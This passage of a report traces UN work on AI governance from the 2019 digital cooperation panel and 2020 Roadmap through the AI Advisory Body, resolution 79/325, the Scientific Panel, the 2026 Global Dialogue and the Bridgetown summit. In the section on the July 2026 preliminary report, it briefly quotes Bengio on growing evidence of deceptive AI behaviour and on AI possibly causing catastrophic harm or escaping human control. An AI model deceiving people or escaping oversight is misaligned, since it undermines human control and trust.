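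The panel also put forward three models for international cooperation and did not choose between them:

- **Internet Governance Forum Plus** would strengthen the existing forum, which produces discussion but few results. It would gain a unit to develop policy proposals, another to speed up cooperation on particular issues, and a help desk.
- **Distributed co-governance** would follow the bodies that run the internet's technical standards. Networks of experts, companies, governments and civil society would each work out norms on an issue, and governments could then decide whether to turn them into law.
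- **A digital commons architecture** would borrow from the way states handle shared domains such as space and the sea. Separate tracks would develop norms and guidance on particular subjects, and participants would meet regularly to compare lessons, with the UN in a light coordinating role.

All three are multistakeholder. None would create a regulator, and none resembles a treaty organization such as the International Atomic Energy Agency.

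The panel's membership was open to the objection that people from companies with a large stake in future rules were helping to propose how the world should make them, while most governments had no one on the panel. Jack Ma, one of the co-chairs, was executive chairman of Alibaba, and Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, worked for Google. In the Roadmap that followed, Guterres wrote that members had served in their personal capacities and came from an "unprecedented mix" of disciplines, sectors and regions. This is a fair answer to the charge that companies were formally represented, but a weaker answer to the worry about shared assumptions, since people who have spent their careers in the industry may favour voluntary cooperation without being told to.

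### From the panel's report to the Roadmap

After the report came out, UN officials contacted member states and more than 300 organizations. Over 100 governments and organizations replied, some offering to lead or join discussions. Hochschild, then the Secretary-General's special adviser for the UN's 75th anniversary, coordinated the work. He had already briefed delegates at the ITU Council on the panel's findings, according to ITU's *How we can foster digital cooperation in the ‘age of interdependence’*. Groups of experts then discussed how to put the recommendations into practice, according to the Chinese edition of the Roadmap on the United Nations library's site.

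UNESCO was one of the "co-champions" that led the follow-up to recommendation 3C. At the time, it was drafting a global standard on the ethics of AI, which its own member states, rather than the panel, had ordered in November 2019 (UN Chief Executives Board, 2020). They adopted the finished text two years later. Another co-champion was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. Its involvement brought those risks into the process, which the strategy had not addressed.

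Guterres published his response, the *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, in June 2020. The Roadmap gives AI its own section, whereas the strategy had covered it as one technology among many. He identified three problems: developing countries were largely absent from the main international discussions of AI, the many existing initiatives lacked coordination, and governments needed more expertise to use and oversee the technology.

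The Secretary-General's remedy was a multistakeholder advisory body on global AI cooperation. According to CADE's *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body*, it would offer guidance on AI that is trustworthy, safe, sustainable, based on human rights and conducive to peace, and would give its members a place to share good practice and discuss standards. Its members would include member states, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society groups. The body would also take up one of the strategy's commitments, since the United Nations' *Providing Global Steerage on Artificial Intelligence* lists building capacity in AI among the body's main tasks.

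Guterres did not form the AI Advisory Body until October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, traces the body to the Roadmap. The strategy did not propose a standing body on AI, and any link between the strategy and the Advisory Body is indirect, through the panel.

Guterres's plan for cooperation in general was close to the first of the panel's models. He proposed strengthening the Internet Governance Forum with a high-level multistakeholder body to address urgent issues and pass on the forum's ideas. In March 2021 more than 170 civil society groups, organized by the Just Net Coalition, asked him to drop the plan. They argued that the new body would give large technology companies a privileged place in making policy on their own conduct, and that the companies could gain more influence by helping to fund it.

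The main reply to this criticism is in the Roadmap itself, under which the body would relay proposals to decision-making institutions but make no decisions of its own. Supporters of multistakeholder governance also point out that companies and engineers run most of the internet, so rules written without them may not work. The critics still had a point, because a group that selects which ideas reach governments has influence even without a vote. Despite the criticism, Guterres appointed the forum's Leadership Panel in August 2022, and Cerf became its chair.

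### The Technology Envoy

Guterres had said he "may consider" appointing a Technology Envoy. The panel did little to push him further; its members wrote that they understood he might appoint one. He made a firm commitment in the Roadmap, where he said he intended to appoint an envoy in 2021.

Guterres chose Hochschild for the post in January 2021, more than a year after the period covered by the strategy's commitments ended. Hochschild had overseen the strategy's implementation and then the follow-up to the panel, but he left the post the same year. Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an Assistant Secretary-General in the UN's department of economic and social affairs, ran the office in the meantime. In June 2022 Guterres appointed Gill, the former co-director of the panel's secretariat.

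By then the job had grown well beyond dealing with the technology industry. The office Gill took over was mainly responsible for carrying out the Roadmap, and its work included coordinating the plan for an AI advisory body, according to ITU's description of the office's AI activities.

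## The UN's AI bodies, 2023 to December 2026

Guterres convened the AI Advisory Body on 26 October 2023, more than three years after he announced it in the Roadmap. According to the United Nations, it had 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity for 12 months. The body could only advise, and member states made most of the important decisions that followed. They turned two of its seven proposals into the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and in 2027 they can decide whether to keep both.

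### What the Advisory Body proposed

In its final report of September 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body argued that existing efforts to govern AI left out most of the world. It examined seven initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit on AI safety in 2023. Seven countries had joined all of them, which was the maximum possible because one was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. Another 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of 54 African countries but none of the 29 in the UN's Western group.

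The body made seven recommendations, which had fared very differently by December 2026.

| Proposal | What came of it | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel on AI | The Scientific Panel, whose members took office in February 2026 | Member states |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | The Global Dialogue, once a year for up to two days | Member states |
| Exchange for AI standards | Not in resolution 79/325 | |
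| Network of centres to build capacity | More than 20 states had nominated centres by July 2026 | Guterres and the states that volunteered |
| Global fund for AI | Still a proposal, with a target of $3 billion | Guterres |
| Framework for AI training data | Not in resolution 79/325 | |
| AI office in the Secretariat | A broader office for digital technology, built on the Technology Envoy's | Member states and Guterres |

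The members preferred a light network of institutions, because larger ones are hard to build, and did not recommend an international AI agency. They added that AI might one day require "harder functions" such as verification and enforcement. The report reflects a majority consensus, so not every member supported every point.

### The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325

On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* quotes paragraph 56 of the Compact, in which governments committed to establishing a scientific panel on AI and starting a global dialogue on AI governance.

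Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Scientific Panel "the direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation. This is roughly right, but the body's final report came out the same month as the Compact, so governments probably relied more on its interim report and their own negotiations. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that their organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had also proposed a panel to the Advisory Body.

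In the Compact, governments also asked Guterres to propose a new office that would build on the Technology Envoy's office. In January 2025 the envoy's office became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, still under Gill. In 2018 Guterres had said he "may consider" creating the envoy's post, and its office was now a regular part of the Secretariat.

Governments then spent most of 2025 working out what the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue would do. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks, which began in January and had reached a fifth reading of the draft by May, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still wanted strong capacity building. The United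 Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that the European Union had put more weight on the panel's scientific independence. The United States did not call for a vote on the resolution, although it did on another text at the same meeting.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) is narrower than the Advisory Body's proposals and confines both bodies to civilian AI. The Advisory Body had proposed quarterly research digests, special reports on new risks and a forum where states could share information about serious AI incidents. The resolution provides for one report a year, with shorter briefs as the panel sees fit, and doesn't mention incidents. Guterres must support both bodies "within existing resources", and the resolution invites states, companies and foundations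 to make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

### The Scientific Panel and the vote on its members

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates from an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, none can be a UN employee, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

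Their task is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, they could report that a common safety test is unreliable, but they are not supposed to tell governments which law to pass. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly and hear its views at most twice a year.

Guterres chose his 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). When the list reached the General Assembly in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Newsday reported that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The Assembly had established the panel, although Newsday credited Guterres with doing so.

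The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, citing links to Russian state institutions.

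### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, less than five months after its members took office. The panel's central warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, security, human rights and children. The panel also says that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but may miss the chance to act if they wait for clear evidence.

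In the press release, Bengio cited "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior" and said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause "catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him. He was saying that nobody can yet rule out a catastrophe, which is a weaker claim than predicting one. By contrast, Guterres did not mention the possibility of AI escaping human control in the 2018 strategy.

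Ressa warned that the forces driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits. In November the panel followed up with a brief on capacity building. It recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages, since models perform far worse in many of them and can be less safe, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

### The first Global Dialogue

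The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. His claim is hard to take literally, because every member state had a seat in the General Assembly when it adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. But the number is close to the Advisory Body's 118, and the Dialogue clearly drew in many governments that earlier initiatives had not.

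Guterres opened the meeting with four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. He wanted common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of checking their risks. In justice, health care and policing, he said, machines could inform decisions but humans had to make them. He also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can access, prevent it from making sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a person. The full speech is in the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

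The Dialogue's formal result was an 18-page summary that the co-chairs released on 8 September. The Dialogue was not meant to produce an agreement between governments, and it did not. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw views converging on AI's promise for development and on the gaps in computing power, data and skills that decide which countries benefit. They also acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

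On 16 October, the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as the new co-chairs, and they have been preparing the second Dialogue since then. It will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Their job is harder than their predecessors' because the resolution requires them to hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The results will feed into a review of the Compact in September 2027. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue continue, although the current panel members' terms run until February 2029.

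### The network and the fund

In Geneva, Guterres said more than 20 states had nominated centres for a Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which is meant to share knowledge and give developing countries better access to training. He also promised that he would "shortly" send the General Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power.

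In the Compact, member states asked Guterres for a report on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity, and he delivered it in July 2025. It set out how every country could reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion for a fund, which he described as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026)). He said in Geneva that private investors put nearly half a trillion dollars into AI infrastructure in 2025, and the target is about 0.6 per cent of that.

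The fund was still a proposal in late November 2026, and no government or company appears to have publicly pledged money to it by then. The amount is small by the industry's standards but large for a voluntary UN fund while donors are cutting back. Without the fund, the network may do little more than match countries with existing programmes.

### The dispute over the UN's role

The case for the UN rests mainly on its membership. Joris de Mooij argues in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that no other forum brings all countries together on formally equal terms, with companies, academics and civil society also taking part. But he adds that this breadth makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. The argument is strongest for capacity building, because the countries with the greatest needs have been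 absent from other forums. It is weaker for the safety of the most advanced models, because only a few governments have authority over the companies that build them, and the United States, home to most of those companies, rejects the UN's role.

The American objection exaggerates what the two bodies can do. The Scientific Panel can't prescribe policy, and the Dialogue can't make binding rules. The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, under President Biden. But the worry about where the process is heading has some basis, because Guterres has asked for common standards for advanced systems and, more recently, for independent oversight of them, which goes well beyond assessment and discussion. The American delegation in New Delhi had also warned against centralized control of AI, according to The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global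 summit* (2026).

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, raises different doubts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the panel and a bigger role in nominating experts, but richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance. Yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, and Oweke questions whether the panel can be shielded from these companies. Excluding their employees altogether would limit the panel's expertise, since much of the knowledge about advanced AI is inside companies.

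Another difficulty is that the AI panel has to report every year. The UN-backed climate panel, the IPCC, takes six or seven years over an assessment, which leaves time for governments and outside experts to review drafts. The AI panel's briefs get less scrutiny than its reports. Oweke also calls the resolution vague, because it doesn't say how the panel should make its rules of procedure. Britain had asked the members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. That seems a minimum requirement, because governments do not approve the AI panel's text line by line, as they do the IPCC's summaries.

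The complaint about duplication applies both inside and outside the UN. The G7, the OECD and a series of AI summits address some of the same issues. For example, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes commitments on child safety that advanced economies discussed the same summer, and these overlap with the pledge Guterres proposed in Geneva. Within the UN, Oweke writes, agencies compete for mandates as donor money shrinks. Governments didn't want to leave the panel's secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, so they turned to the wider group of agencies that work on AI.

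### Work on AI by other routes

Much of the UN's work on AI is separate from the Advisory Body. UNESCO's member states adopted their recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, two years before Guterres convened the body. UNESCO has since added a method for governments to assess how ready they are for AI and another for judging the ethical impact of particular systems. In a 2021 report, the UN's human rights office, then under Michelle Bachelet, recommended banning AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law and suspending the sale and use of high-risk ones. Hickok and colleagues credit the report with helping campaigners who want "red lines" for AI.

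Autonomous weapons are discussed separately because resolution 79/325 excludes military AI. A group of government experts discusses them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's talks began before the 2018 strategy, and in late 2026 it was still working towards a binding instrument. The General Assembly has also passed resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI more generally. In Geneva, Guterres repeated his call for international law to ban weapons that select and kill people without human control, but only states can agree to such a ban.

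### Bridgetown and the succession

World leaders' interest in AI grew during Guterres's time in office. Three leaders raised it at the General Assembly's annual high-level meetings in 2017, and 135 raised concerns about it in 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November 2026 Guterres and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where he called on states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. His proposal comes close to the "harder functions" that the Advisory Body had left for later.

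Guterres wants states to finish the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). In its closing call, the summit also urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, thought a country buying access to an AI model should be able to cut it off in an emergency. None of this binds states, and Guterres will not be in office to follow up.

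His term ends on 31 December 2026, and as of 4 December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor. A tenth secret straw poll failed on 30 November. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, led with 11 votes in favour and four against, but two of the four came from permanent members, who can veto a candidate. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight in favour and five against, one of them from a permanent member. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) lists AI, climate change and the wars in Iran and Ukraine among the subjects that divide the permanent members.

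Some diplomats think one of the UN's under-secretaries-general could serve as a caretaker from 1 January. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue would continue in any case, because the General Assembly created them. The fund and the risk framework are less secure, since both still need a Secretary-General willing to argue for them.
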